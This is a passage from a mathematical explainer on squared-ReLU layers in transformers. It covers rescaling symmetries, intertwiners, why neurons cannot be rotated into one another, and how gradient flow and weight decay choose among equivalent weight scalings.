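Every neuron in the layer uses the same gains, so changing the gains can rescale all the neurons together but not a single neuron alone. In a layer without biases, doubling every gain doubles every pre-activation and quadruples every activation, so dividing all the output weights by 4 restores the output.

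The layer then adds its output f(x) to the token's vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Rescaling a neuron changes its activation inside the layer but not f(x), so neither the residual stream after the addition nor anything later layers compute from it changes.

Residual connections restrict some other symmetries. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* notes that when residual connections join several layers, any transformation of their outputs must be the same for all of them. Each neuron inside the feed-forward layer can still have its own factor, because the residual connection goes around the layer and joins its input to its output.

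A transformer can have a separate symmetry that does rescale the residual stream. Suppose it normalises the stream before every layer and again before the final prediction. Doubling both the initial token vectors and everything the attention and feed-forward layers add to them doubles the whole stream. Each normalisation removes the doubling, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that most implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

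This second symmetry doubles u for every neuron and leaves w unchanged, so every norm product doubles. The ranking of neurons within a model stays the same, but the norm products can differ between two models that make identical predictions. Comparing neurons across models therefore requires measuring their contributions relative to the size of the residual stream.

### Gated and untied variants

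Adding a second set of input weights usually gives a neuron a second scale factor that can be chosen freely. Wang and colleagues' gated form, ReLU²GLU, has the activation max(0, w·x)²(v·x). Multiplying w by a and v by c multiplies this activation by a²c, so dividing the output weights by a²c keeps the output unchanged.

With w = (3, 4), v = (1, 0), u = 2 and the input (1, 0.5), the activation is 25 and the contribution is 50. Scaling w by a = 2 and v by c = 3 gives w = (6, 8) and v = (3, 0), so the activation becomes 100 × 3 = 300. The output weight u becomes 2/12, so the contribution is still 50.

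Only a has to be positive. The projection v·x doesn't pass through a ReLU, so c can be negative. A negative c flips the signs of both v and u, so the sign of u alone is no longer meaningful. The invariant norm product for this layer is ‖w‖²‖v‖‖u‖ instead of ‖w‖²‖u‖.

The full Q-Sparse method keeps only one of these two scales, because it zeroes all but the largest activations. If it can keep only one of two neurons with activations of 25 and 36, it keeps the second. Rescaling the first with a = 2 and c = 1 raises its activation to 100, so the method keeps the first instead, and changing u can't undo this.

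The remaining rescaling has c = 1/a², which leaves the activation unchanged. With a = 2 and c = ¼, the example's activation is 100 × 0.25 = 25, as before, so Q-Sparse keeps the same entries and u doesn't need to change. This applies to the models with ordinary weights, but the BitNet versions divide each weight by the average size of the weights in the matrix, then round it to one of three values. Enlarging one neuron's weights changes that average, which can change how the other neurons' weights are rounded.

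Another variant multiplies two ReLUs with separate input weights, so its activation is max(0, w·x) max(0, v·x). Scaling w by a and v by c leaves the output unchanged if a and c are both positive and the output weights are divided by ac. Setting v = w turns this variant into squared ReLU, as it does for ReGLU. Keeping the two sets of weights equal requires c = a, which removes one of the two free scales and changes the divisor from ac to a².

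| Layer | Activation, without biases | Divide u by | Free scales per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, w·x) | a | 1 |
| Squared ReLU | max(0, w·x)² | a² | 1 |
| ReGLU | max(0, w·x)(v·x) | ac | 2 |
| Product of two ReLUs | max(0, w·x) max(0, v·x) | ac | 2 |
| ReLU²GLU | max(0, w·x)²(v·x) | a²c | 2 |
| SwiGLU | Swish(w·x)(v·x) | c | 1 |

SwiGLU has only one free scale because Swish is not homogeneous. Changing the length of w changes the shape of the neuron's response, but rescaling u can still cancel a change in the length of v.

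Swish has a parameter β that controls how sharply it bends near zero, and SwiGLU normally fixes β at 1. Głuch and Urbanke restore the missing scale by letting each neuron learn its own β. They show that multiplying w by a then leaves the output unchanged if we divide both β and u by a.

### Clipped squared ReLU and squared GELU

Clipping activations at a maximum value breaks the exact symmetry. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) studied very large activations, or spikes, in small language models, and tested versions of squared ReLU that clip activations at 15 or 50. With a limit of 50, the example neuron's activation stays at 25 and its contribution stays at 50. After rescaling with a = 2, the activation would be 100, but clipping reduces it to 50. Since u is now 0.5, the contribution falls to 25.

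With clipping, a neuron's scale therefore affects the output. The neuron can contribute at most the limit times ‖u‖, so one with short input weights and long output weights can contribute more before it is clipped. If each neuron had its own limit, multiplying that limit by a² would restore the symmetry.

*Bug or Feature²* found that clipping at 15 performed worse than clipping at 50, and suggested that the lower limit suppresses large activations that carry useful information. A layer clipped at 15 can compute any function that a layer clipped at 50 can, so the worse performance can't be due to a limit on what the layer can compute. Multiplying every neuron's input weights by √(15/50), or about 0.55, and its output weights by 50/15 converts a layer clipped at 50 into an equivalent one clipped at 15. An activation of 40 then becomes 12, which is below the lower limit, and the larger output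 weights restore its original contribution to the output.

The difference must therefore come from training. If both models start with weights of similar size, the lower limit clips more activations early on, and a clipped activation passes no gradient back to the input weights. Training could shrink the input weights to avoid the limit, but it may not do so. This explanation fits the paper's suggestion if "large" means large relative to the scale of the weights.

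Squared GELU, which squares GELU's output, loses the exact symmetry for a different reason. GELU bends near zero over a fixed range of pre-activations, so enlarging w makes the bend cover a narrower range of the neuron's inputs. The table shows the contribution of a neuron with u = 2 before and after we double w and divide u by 4.

| Original pre-activation | Squared GELU, before | Squared GELU, after | Squared ReLU, before and after |
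|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 5 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50 |

The symmetry is almost exact for large positive pre-activations, where GELU is close to ReLU. At a pre-activation of 1, the contribution rises by 35%. Larger values of a bring the neuron closer to squared ReLU, and with a = 4 the contribution at that pre-activation is within 0.01% of 2. So if two versions of a trained network are equivalent with squared ReLU, switching to squared GELU changes the output less in the version whose neurons have longer input weight vectors.

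## Why can squared-ReLU neurons not be rotated into one another?

Rescaling and reordering both leave every neuron's contribution intact. A more drastic change would mix neurons. Rotating two neurons through an angle θ replaces their input weights w₁ and w₂ with

w₁ cos θ + w₂ sin θ and −w₁ sin θ + w₂ cos θ,

and combines their biases in the same way. (Rotating the coordinates of the input x is a different operation. It changes the numbers in each w but leaves every pre-activation as it was.)

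If rotating neurons into one another could leave the layer's output unchanged, perhaps after an adjustment to the output weights, individual neurons would be as arbitrary as a choice of coordinate axes. Squared ReLU allows this only at special weights. Whether a particular mix changes the output can depend on the output weights, so it helps to start with the mixes that work for every choice of output weights.

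### Intertwiners

An intertwiner of an activation function σ is an invertible matrix A for which some matrix B satisfies

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every vector x,

with σ applied to each coordinate. Here x stands for the list of a layer's pre-activations. Multiplying the pre-activations by A then has the same effect as multiplying the activations by B, which the output weights can undo by absorbing the inverse of B.

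*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* introduces this definition and lists the intertwiners of six functions. For ReLU, they are the matrices A = PD, where P is a permutation matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and B = A. For xᵈ, A has the same form, but the diagonal entries of D can be any nonzero numbers, and B is A with each entry raised to the power d.

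A theorem in the paper's appendix covers squared ReLU, which is not on the list. Under this theorem, if an activation function is nonlinear and differentiable except at finitely many points, every intertwiner is a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix.

For squared ReLU, a direct proof needs only three kinds of test input. Let aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ be the entries of A and B, and let eⱼ be the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere.

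If x = −eⱼ, then x has no positive coordinate, so σ(x) = 0 and therefore σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) = 0. Coordinate i of σ(Ax) is max(0, −aᵢⱼ)², which is zero only if aᵢⱼ ≥ 0. This holds for every i and j, so A has no negative entries.

With x = eⱼ, coordinate i of the equation reads aᵢⱼ² = bᵢⱼ, so B is A with each entry squared.

With x = eⱼ + eₖ, where j and k differ, coordinate i reads

(aᵢⱼ + aᵢₖ)² = aᵢⱼ² + aᵢₖ².

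Expanding the left side leaves 2aᵢⱼaᵢₖ = 0, so each row of A has at most one nonzero entry. An invertible matrix has at least one nonzero entry in every row and column, so A has exactly one in each, and that entry is positive. Therefore A = PD, where P is a permutation matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries, and squaring the entries of A gives B = PD². Every matrix A of this form is an intertwiner, because it reorders the coordinates and rescales them by positive factors.

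For example, let A turn (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, 2x₁). With x = (3, 5), Ax is (5, 6) and σ(Ax) is (25, 36). The matrix B turns (σ(x₁), σ(x₂)) into (σ(x₂), 4σ(x₁)), which is also (25, 4 × 9) = (25, 36).

The plain square x² satisfies the same equations for eⱼ and eⱼ + eₖ, so its intertwiners cannot mix neurons either. The two activations differ only in the test with −eⱼ, where the plain square gives (−aᵢⱼ)² = aᵢⱼ² and so allows negative entries. The cutoff at zero therefore rules out sign changes in the intertwiners, but it is not needed to rule out rotations.

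ReLU is linear on positive inputs, so the input eⱼ + eₖ can't be used to tell whether aᵢⱼ and aᵢₖ can both be nonzero. The input eⱼ − eₖ gives max(0, aᵢⱼ − aᵢₖ) = aᵢⱼ, which forces at least one of the two entries to be zero.

| Function | Intertwiners A | Matrix B | Input that rules out mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | PD, D positive | PD | eⱼ − eₖ |
| Squared ReLU | PD, D positive | PD² | eⱼ + eₖ |
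| x² | PD, D nonzero | PD² | eⱼ + eₖ |

### Rotating neurons with equal output weights

An intertwiner has to work for every choice of output weights, whereas a layer-level symmetry only has to work for the layer's actual weights. A layer can therefore have symmetries that don't come from an intertwiner, and the cutoff does affect whether these include rotations.

Take two neurons with input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), no biases, and output weights of 1. With plain squares, the layer computes x₁² + x₂². Rotating the neurons by 45° changes the input weights to (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, and the output becomes

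(x₁ + x₂)²/2 + (x₂ − x₁)²/2 = x₁² + x₂².

Each of the new squares contains the product x₁x₂, which no combination of x₁² and x₂² can produce, so this rotation is not an intertwiner. But the two product terms have opposite signs, so they cancel at every angle when the output weights are equal.

With squared ReLU, the output changes:

| Input | Plain squares, before and after | Squared ReLU, before | Squared ReLU, after |
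|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Geometrically, the plain-square output is the squared distance from x to the origin, which a rotation leaves in place. The squared-ReLU output is the squared distance from x to the quadrant where neither neuron is active. For the input (1, −1), the nearest point of that quadrant is (0, −1), at a distance of 1, so the output is 1. The 45° rotation turns the quadrant so that (1, −1) lies on its edge, and the output falls to 0.

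Smaller rotations also change the output. For angles up to 45°, the output at (1, −1) is 1 − sin 2θ, so a 1° rotation lowers it from 1 to about 0.965.

The rotation preserves the sum of the layer's outputs at x and −x, but changes how much of it comes from each input. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = z², this sum equals the plain-square layer's output at x, which the rotation leaves unchanged. In the table, the squared-ReLU outputs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) add up to 2 both before and after the rotation.

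### How much freedom plain squares have

A plain-square layer with a single output and no biases computes xᵀMx, where

M = Σᵢ uᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ.

Any change to the weights that preserves the matrix M leaves the output the same. Suppose the layer has m neurons with linearly independent input weights of length d. It then has m(d + 1) weights, while the symmetric matrices of rank m form a space of only md − m(m − 1)/2 dimensions. The difference,

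m(m + 1)/2,

is the number of independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the function. Rescalings account for m of them, and the other m(m − 1)/2 are rotations, one for each pair of neurons. A squared-ReLU layer has only the m rescalings. With 100 neurons, that is 5,050 free directions for plain squares and 100 for squared ReLU.

If two output weights have different sizes but the same sign, the neurons can still rotate after a rescaling makes the output weights equal. With opposite signs, a "hyperbolic rotation" takes the place of the ordinary one. For example,

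(1.25x₁ + 0.75x₂)² − (0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂)² = x₁² − x₂².

Transformer layers usually have more neurons than input coordinates, so the neurons' input weight vectors cannot all be linearly independent, which gives plain squares even more freedom. A layer with 768 inputs, 3,072 neurons and one output has 2,362,368 weights, but M has only 295,296 independent entries. At typical weights, a layer of plain squares can therefore move in 2,067,072 independent directions in weight space without changing its output, compared with 3,072 for squared ReLU.

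A real layer has many outputs, which removes most of the freedom to rotate neurons. Neurons whose output weight vectors are parallel can still rotate among themselves, because the products cancel in every output coordinate. But if the two example neurons have output weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the layer outputs x₁² and x₂² separately. A rotation then adds an x₁x₂ term to each output, and nothing cancels it.

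Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) make this precise using tensor decompositions in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*. Each output coordinate has its own matrix M, and stacking these matrices gives a three-dimensional array, or tensor. Each neuron contributes one term to the tensor, the outer product of u, w and w. The neurons are unique exactly when the tensor splits into m such terms in only one way, apart from reordering and rescaling.

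Their sufficient condition for uniqueness depends on two numbers. Let k_in be the largest k for which every choice of k input weight vectors is linearly independent, and define k_out in the same way for the output weight vectors. For plain squares, the condition is

2 ≥ (2m − k_out)/(k_in − 1).

If all m input vectors are independent, k_in is m and the condition simplifies to k_out ≥ 2, meaning that no output vector is zero and no two are parallel. This agrees with the rotations described above. With a single output, k_out is at most 1, so the condition fails. Usevich and colleagues accordingly require a power of at least 3 in their single-output result.

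Uniqueness is harder to establish for wide layers. With 768 inputs and 768 outputs, typical weights have k_in = k_out = 768, and the condition guarantees uniqueness for up to 1,151 neurons. According to the paper, uniqueness is impossible for plain squares with more than d(d + 1)/2 neurons, which is 295,296 here. A layer with 3,072 neurons falls between these limits. In *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors*, Domanov and De Lathauwer (2013) derive further conditions for the kind of tensor that arises when neurons outnumber both inputs and outputs.

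Rotations seem unlikely at typical weights of such a layer, because the tensor has about 227 million independent entries and the layer has only 4.7 million weights to match them. This count does not prove uniqueness. Squared ReLU does not need the counting argument, because its cutoff identifies the neurons at any layer width.

### How the cutoff identifies each neuron

With many inputs, the boundary between a neuron's active and inactive sides is the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. For each coordinate u of the output weights, the contribution's matrix of second derivatives is zero on the inactive side and 2uwwᵀ on the active side. The second derivative therefore jumps by

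2uᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ

across neuron i's hyperplane.

The second derivative of the layer is the sum of these matrices over the active neurons, so it stays constant until x crosses a neuron's hyperplane. If the hyperplanes are all different, almost every point on neuron i's hyperplane lies on no other, so any jump there comes from neuron i alone. Someone who could evaluate the layer on any input could find the hyperplanes without seeing the weights, by looking for jumps in the second derivative.

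Take the neuron with w = (3, 4), no bias and u = 2. Its second derivative jumps by

4 × [[9, 12], [12, 16]] = [[36, 48], [48, 64]]

across the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0. The diagonal entries add up to 100, twice the neuron's norm product of 50. The rescaled version with w = (6, 8) and u = 0.5 produces exactly the same jump, so the function reveals the neuron's hyperplane and norm product but not its scale.

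Squared-ReLU neurons cannot be rotated into one another because a continuous change to the weights that preserves the function must also preserve the set of hyperplanes where the function's second derivative jumps. This set is finite, so no hyperplane can move gradually, and each neuron must keep the direction of w and the ratio b/‖w‖. The size of the jump then fixes ‖w‖²u. Each neuron can therefore only be rescaled, so a layer with m neurons has exactly m free directions.

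A plain-square layer has no jumps. Its second derivative is 2Σᵢuᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ everywhere, which reveals the sum over neurons but not the separate terms.

The closest published result for rectified powers appears to be a lemma by Hu and colleagues, who aim to solve differential equations with networks of fixed neurons. It applies to neurons with activation function max(0, z)ʳ whose hyperplanes are all different and all pass through the region of inputs under study. By the lemma, a weighted sum of these neurons can equal a polynomial of degree r or less on that region only if every weight is zero.

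Their proof differentiates the sum r + 1 times along a direction v that is not parallel to any of the hyperplanes. This removes the polynomial and turns each neuron into an infinitely narrow spike on its own hyperplane. For squared ReLU, the third derivative of a neuron is 2(v·w)³ times this spike. Near a point that lies on only one hyperplane, no other term can cancel that neuron's spike, so its weight in the sum must be zero.

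The lemma implies a uniqueness result for squared-ReLU layers. Suppose two layers with m neurons each compute the same function, and the neurons of one have nonzero output weights and distinct hyperplanes. Subtracting one layer from the other gives zero, so by the lemma every neuron in one layer must have a partner in the other with the same hyperplane and the same jump. Partners can differ by a positive rescaling, and they may also be active on opposite sides of the hyperplane. Subtracting partners active on opposite sides leaves quadratic terms, which must cancel across the layer.

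Similar results exist for ReLU, whose first derivative jumps rather than its second. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes an earlier theorem for networks with one layer of neurons. If two such networks satisfy the theorem's condition and compute the same function, one can be turned into the other by permuting its neurons and rescaling them by positive factors.

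### Exceptions at special weights

The argument assumes that different neurons have different hyperplanes. In the opposite pairs that add up to a plain square, the two neurons share a hyperplane and their jumps cancel, so Hu and colleagues exclude such pairs.

Two pairs of squared-ReLU neurons with opposite input weights can rotate together. For example, four neurons with input weights (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and output weights of 1 compute x₁² + x₂², and rotating all four by the same angle leaves this function unchanged. Rotating only one neuron from each pair would change it.

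Trained neurons are unlikely to match so exactly, but if they nearly match, rotating them can change the output only a little. Suppose the neurons (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have output weights of 0.9 instead of 1. Rotating all four neurons by 45° changes the output at (−1, 1) from 1.9 to 2. For the two unpaired neurons in the earlier table, the output at this input changed from 1 to 2.

Neurons that share a hyperplane and are active on the same side allow another continuous change. Their activations are proportional, so shifting output weight from one neuron to the other can leave their combined output unchanged.

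Sign flips are a separate exception. Replacing w, b and u with −w, −b and −u keeps the neuron's hyperplane and its jump, but makes the neuron active on the other side. Because σ(z) + σ(−z) = z², the flip changes the neuron's contribution from uσ(z) to −uσ(−z) = uσ(z) − uz². A set of neurons can flip together without changing the layer's output only if their uz² terms add up to zero, or to a constant that the output bias b₂ can absorb.

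An example with four neurons uses the identity

2x₁² + 2x₂² − (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 0.

Suppose four neurons have input weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and output weights 2, 2, −1 and −1. At the input (1, −1), the pre-activations are 1, −1, 0 and 2, and the output is 2 − 4 = −2. Flipping the signs of all the input and output weights changes the pre-activations to −1, 1, 0 and −2, and the output weights to −2, −2, 1 and 1. Only the neuron with pre-activation 1 is now active, so the output is again −2. The two layers give the same output for every other input too, although no rescaling or reordering turns one into the other.

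The cancellation requires an exact relation between the weights. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy such a relation with probability zero, however wide the layer. Even when the relation holds, a flip is a single jump to another set of weights and does not create a continuous path of equivalent weights.

Flipping the signs of w and b changes a ReLU neuron's output by a linear term, because max(0, −z) = max(0, z) − z. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) uses this identity in its proof for deep networks. For typical weights that meet the paper's conditions, these linear terms cannot cancel, so no set of neurons in the last hidden layer can be flipped without changing the network's function.

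### When the data hide the cutoff

Rotations can also leave the output unchanged when the inputs are restricted. If every input activates both neurons, squared ReLU behaves like a plain square, and rotations become possible. Suppose the neurons (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal output weights and only receive inputs that point between 30° and 60° above the x₁ axis. Any rotation of less than 30° in either direction keeps both neurons active on all these inputs, so the output stays the same. The rotation would change the output for an input such as (1, −1).

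A neuron that no input activates has even more freedom. Its weights can change in any way that keeps it inactive.

Normalising the inputs does not by itself put them all on one side of a neuron's cutoff hyperplane. Root-mean-square normalisation places the inputs on a sphere of radius √d. Without a bias, the hyperplane passes through the centre of this sphere, so it cuts the surface. With a bias, the hyperplane lies |b|/‖w‖ from the centre and misses the sphere if that distance is greater than √d. For the neuron with w = (3, 4), this happens when |b| is greater than about 7.07. With b = 8, the neuron is active on every normalised input, and with b = −8 it is active on none. Real token vectors may also occupy only a small part of the sphere, so they can all lie on one side of a hyperplane that cuts it.

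Stock and Gribonval (2021) study this problem for ReLU in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*. For networks with one layer of neurons, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering the weights, apart from rescaling and reordering, from the function's values on a bounded set of inputs. They also give conditions under which a finite sample of inputs determines a deeper network's weights locally, meaning among nearby settings. Which rotations a trained squared-ReLU layer can undergo on real text likewise depends on both the data and the activation function.

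### Rotating the neurons of a trained network

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* includes an experiment that measures how much damage a rotation does. The researchers trained a small five-layer image classifier with ReLU activations for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. The network had no residual connections, and they left out batch normalisation to stay close to the theory. Its accuracy was about 87%.

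The researchers multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a matrix A. A was either a random intertwiner, made from a random permutation and random positive scale factors, or a random orthogonal matrix, which mixes all the layer's channels. (A channel is the convolutional counterpart of a neuron, applied at every position in the image.) They then froze the network up to and including this layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The "rotation penalty" is the accuracy the network lost.

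Multiplying the next weight matrix by the inverse of B cancels an intertwiner exactly. For a random orthogonal matrix, such a correction exists with probability zero. In ten trials, the intertwiners produced significantly smaller penalties than the orthogonal matrices, as the theory predicts.

The experiment supports the distinction between intertwiners and rotations in ReLU networks. Squared ReLU has the same intertwiners and the same cutoff, so the result would probably be in the same direction, but the size of the penalty might differ. Large activations grow quadratically under squared ReLU, which might make the later layers easier or harder to retrain.

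Repeating the experiment with squared ReLU would also not isolate the effect of the cutoff. Plain squares have no rotations among their intertwiners either, so a network built from them could show a penalty too. A sharper test would rescale neurons with parallel output weights until those weights match, then rotate only those neurons. With plain squares, the output should stay the same, so any change with squared ReLU would be due to the cutoff.

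The same researchers also tested whether permutations and rescalings explain the differences between separately trained ReLU networks. They joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and trained only the connecting layer. When this layer could apply any affine transformation to the channels, the combined network nearly matched the accuracy of the originals. When it could only permute and rescale channels, the loss of accuracy was below 10% at all but one of the layers they tried.

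Reordering and rescaling neurons could therefore account for much of the difference between two trained networks, but the remaining gap means the networks are not exact copies. This does not conflict with the uniqueness results, which apply to networks that compute the same function. Two networks trained from different starting points usually compute slightly different functions.

García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, used the form of the intertwiners to make separately trained networks easier to combine. Before comparing the networks' internal vectors, they normalised each coordinate over a batch of data, which cancels any rescaling of individual neurons. This improved results when they joined networks trained on different languages without training a connecting layer. The method should cancel the rescalings of squared ReLU equally well, because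 multiplying a neuron's activations by a² instead of a still only changes their scale.

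## Which of the equivalent scalings does training choose?

Under idealised gradient descent, a neuron's initial weights determine which of its equivalent scalings training reaches. Weight decay instead pulls each neuron that it doesn't shrink to zero towards ‖w‖² = 2‖u‖², and it penalises one large neuron less than two small ones with the same combined output. Practical optimisers such as Adam follow neither rule exactly.

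### The quantity that gradient flow conserves

It is convenient to count the bias b as one more coordinate of w, so that the symmetry is w → aw, u → u/a². Rescaling doesn't change the training loss L, so the derivative of L with respect to a is zero. At a = 1, w changes at the rate w and u changes at the rate −2u. The chain rule then gives

w·∂L/∂w = 2u·∂L/∂u.

Suppose a neuron with w = (3, 4), no bias and u = 2 receives the input (1, 0.5), and the loss rises by one for each unit of output. Then ∂L/∂w = (20, 10) and ∂L/∂u = 25, so w · ∂L/∂w = 60 + 40 = 100 and 2u ∂L/∂u = 2 × 2 × 25 = 100.

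Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that w and u move continuously with velocities −∂L/∂w and −∂L/∂u. Under gradient flow, ‖w‖² changes at the rate −2w·∂L/∂w, and 2‖u‖² changes at the rate −4u·∂L/∂u. These rates are equal, so the difference

Q = ‖w‖² − 2‖u‖²

stays constant for each neuron throughout training. The corresponding quantity for ReLU is ‖w‖² − ‖u‖².

Głuch and Urbanke derived this law for rectified powers of any degree p, with p in place of the 2. They tested p = 2 by training a small classifier with two consecutive squared-ReLU layers on 1,000 images from KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. The lengths of the weights followed the law, even though gradient descent takes finite steps.

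When k squared-ReLU layers feed directly into one another, the squared length of the first weight matrix changes 2ᵏ times as much as that of the last. With ten layers, the factor is 1,024. Transformers avoid this compounding because their feed-forward layers don't feed directly into one another, so only the factor of 2 within each layer remains.

Raising a lengthens w and shortens u, so Q takes each value at exactly one point on a neuron's scale orbit. Q and the norm product ‖w‖²‖u‖ therefore determine both lengths. The example neuron has Q = 25 − 8 = 17. If gradient flow doubles its norm product from 50 to 100, it must end with ‖w‖ ≈ 5.84 and ‖u‖ ≈ 2.93. The equivalent neuron with w = (6, 8) and u = 0.5 has Q = 99.5, so it would end with ‖w‖ ≈ 10.07 and ‖u‖ ≈ 0.99 at the same norm product.

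The two versions also learn at different speeds. Under gradient flow, the neuron's contribution on (1, 0.5) changes at a rate proportional to ‖∂L/∂w‖² + ‖∂L/∂u‖². This sum is 500 + 625 = 1,125 for the original neuron and 125 + 10,000 = 10,125 for the rescaled one. Two networks that start with the same function can therefore compute different functions after training.

### Why rotations give no such law

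Not every continuous symmetry leads to a conserved quantity. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) give the exact condition in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*. At each setting of the weights, a symmetry moves them in a particular direction. The symmetry yields a conservation law, at least locally, if these directions form the gradient of some function.

Rescaling moves (w, u) in the direction (w, −2u), which is half the gradient of Q. A rotation's directions are not a gradient, because a rotation moves the weights around a circle and no function can increase all the way around a circle and return to its starting value. Nguyen and Montúfar give the example of a two-layer linear network of 2 × 2 matrices, which has four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conservation laws. The remaining symmetry, a rotation, has no conservation law of its own.

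Nguyen and Montúfar also find every conservation law for networks with the activation function zʳ, provided the function a network computes determines its weights up to rescaling, reordering and a finite number of alternatives. Each neuron has one conserved quantity, ‖w‖² − r‖u‖², which equals Q when r = 2. However, that case covers the plain square z², not squared ReLU.

Part of their argument carries over to squared ReLU. A network cannot have more independent conservation laws than independent continuous symmetries. A squared-ReLU layer whose m neurons have distinct hyperplanes and nonzero output weights has exactly m continuous symmetries, so the m values of Q account for all the laws that hold for every training dataset. A particular dataset can add others. For example, if no training input activates a neuron, gradient flow keeps all its weights constant.

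The laws for one layer still hold when that layer is part of a larger network. Nguyen and Montúfar prove this for many ways of combining layers, including residual connections and mixtures of experts, so their result covers the architectures that use squared ReLU. In a transformer with learned normalisation gains, Q is computed from the stored input weights, not the effective ones, because training adjusts the stored weights.

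### How weight decay balances the lengths

L2 weight decay of strength λ adds (λ/2)(‖w‖² + ‖u‖²) to the loss for each neuron. This penalty gives w and u the extra velocities −λw and −λu. The original loss still has no effect on Q, so

dQ/dt = −2λ‖w‖² + 4λ‖u‖² = −2λQ,

and Q shrinks as e^(−2λt). The initial value of Q matters less and less, and neurons approach the balance ‖w‖² = 2‖u‖², at which w is about 1.41 times as long as u.

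This only describes neurons that some training inputs continue to activate. If no input activates a neuron, weight decay shrinks w and u by the same factor, so Q goes to zero while the ratio ‖w‖/‖u‖ stays where it started. The example neuron would keep its ratio of 2.5 until both norms were negligible. The ratio is guaranteed to approach 1.41 only if the norm product stays away from zero.

Many training set-ups exempt biases from weight decay. At a minimum of the penalised loss, the balance then applies to w without its bias.

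The same balance follows from asking which equivalent version of a neuron has the smallest penalty. Write s for the norm product ‖w‖²‖u‖ and m for ‖w‖². Since ‖u‖ = s/m, the sum of squared lengths is

m + s²/m².

Its derivative, 1 − 2s²/m³, is zero when m³ = 2s². This is the point where ‖w‖² = 2‖u‖², and the sum there is

3 · 2^(−2/3) · s^(2/3) ≈ 1.89 (‖w‖²‖u‖)^(2/3).

The table compares four equivalent versions of the example neuron, all with a norm product of 50.

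| a | ‖w‖ | ‖u‖ | Q = ‖w‖² − 2‖u‖² | ‖w‖² + ‖u‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 8 | −121.75 | 70.25 |
| 0.827 | 4.14 | 2.92 | 0 | 25.65 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 17 | 29 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 99.5 | 100.25 |

For a ReLU neuron, the minimum of ‖w‖² + ‖u‖² over its rescalings is 2‖w‖‖u‖. If ‖w‖ = 1 before rescaling, the minimum is proportional to ‖u‖ for ReLU and to ‖u‖^(2/3) for squared ReLU.

### Why the 2/3 power favours fewer neurons

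Suppose we split a neuron into two with the same direction and half the norm product each. The layer computes the same function. With ReLU, the two halves together cost as much as the original. With squared ReLU, they cost

2 × (1/2)^(2/3) = 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26

times as much, or 26% more. In the example, the cost rises from 25.65 to 32.32. Splitting a neuron into eight equal parts doubles its cost.

An exponent below 1 also makes small neurons hard to sustain. Suppose a neuron lowers the loss by G for each unit of its norm product s, with the directions of w and u fixed. With balanced lengths, its penalty is about 0.945λs^(2/3). As s approaches zero, s^(2/3) becomes much larger than s, so a small enough neuron always costs more than it saves. Increasing s reduces the penalised loss only once

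s > (λ/G)³/4.

With λ = 0.1 and G = 0.5, this threshold is 0.002. Gradient flow shrinks a balanced neuron towards zero if it starts below the threshold and enlarges it if it starts above. Halving λ divides the threshold by eight. A ReLU neuron has no such threshold. It grows from any size if G is greater than λ and shrinks if G is smaller.

As a squared-ReLU neuron's weights approach zero, its effect on the output shrinks faster than its weight-decay penalty. If we shrink all of its weights tenfold, the penalty falls by a factor of 100, but the effect falls by a factor of 1,000. For a ReLU neuron, both fall by a factor of 100. Weight decay can therefore trap a squared-ReLU neuron at zero even if a larger neuron with the same direction would be useful, so the size of the initial weights matters.

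When two balanced squared-ReLU neurons have the same direction, the larger one grows proportionally faster, because ‖u‖ grows at the relative rate 2G‖u‖ − λ. Two balanced ReLU neurons with the same direction both grow at the relative rate G − λ, whatever their size, so the ratio of their norms doesn't change.

This pressure leads to neuron sparsity, meaning that some neurons have zero weights and contribute nothing on any input. Neuron sparsity differs from activation sparsity, in which neurons with nonzero weights output zero on many inputs. The penalty depends only on the weights, so a neuron that is active on every token is penalized as much as one active on 1% of tokens if their norm products are equal.

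Weight decay may even remove rarely active neurons first. A neuron that affects few tokens usually reduces the average loss less, so its G is smaller and its threshold is higher. The 2/3 power therefore cannot by itself explain why most squared-ReLU activations are zero.

Weight decay also favors fewer neurons with ReGLU and ReLU²GLU. The exponent in the penalty depends on how many weight factors a neuron multiplies. A squared-ReLU neuron uses w twice and u once, while a ReGLU neuron uses w, v and u once each. Both have three factors, so both have an exponent of 2/3, and splitting a neuron in two raises the penalty by 26%. ReLU²GLU has four factors, so the exponent is 1/2 and splitting raises the penalty by 41%.

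### Two published versions of the result

*Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers* (Kulick, Petrosyan and Tang, 2026), a paper on removing neurons from trained networks, contains a general form of the 2/3-power result. It fixes each neuron's input weights, including the bias, at length 1 and penalises only the output weights, so that the penalty can't be reduced by shrinking u and lengthening w.

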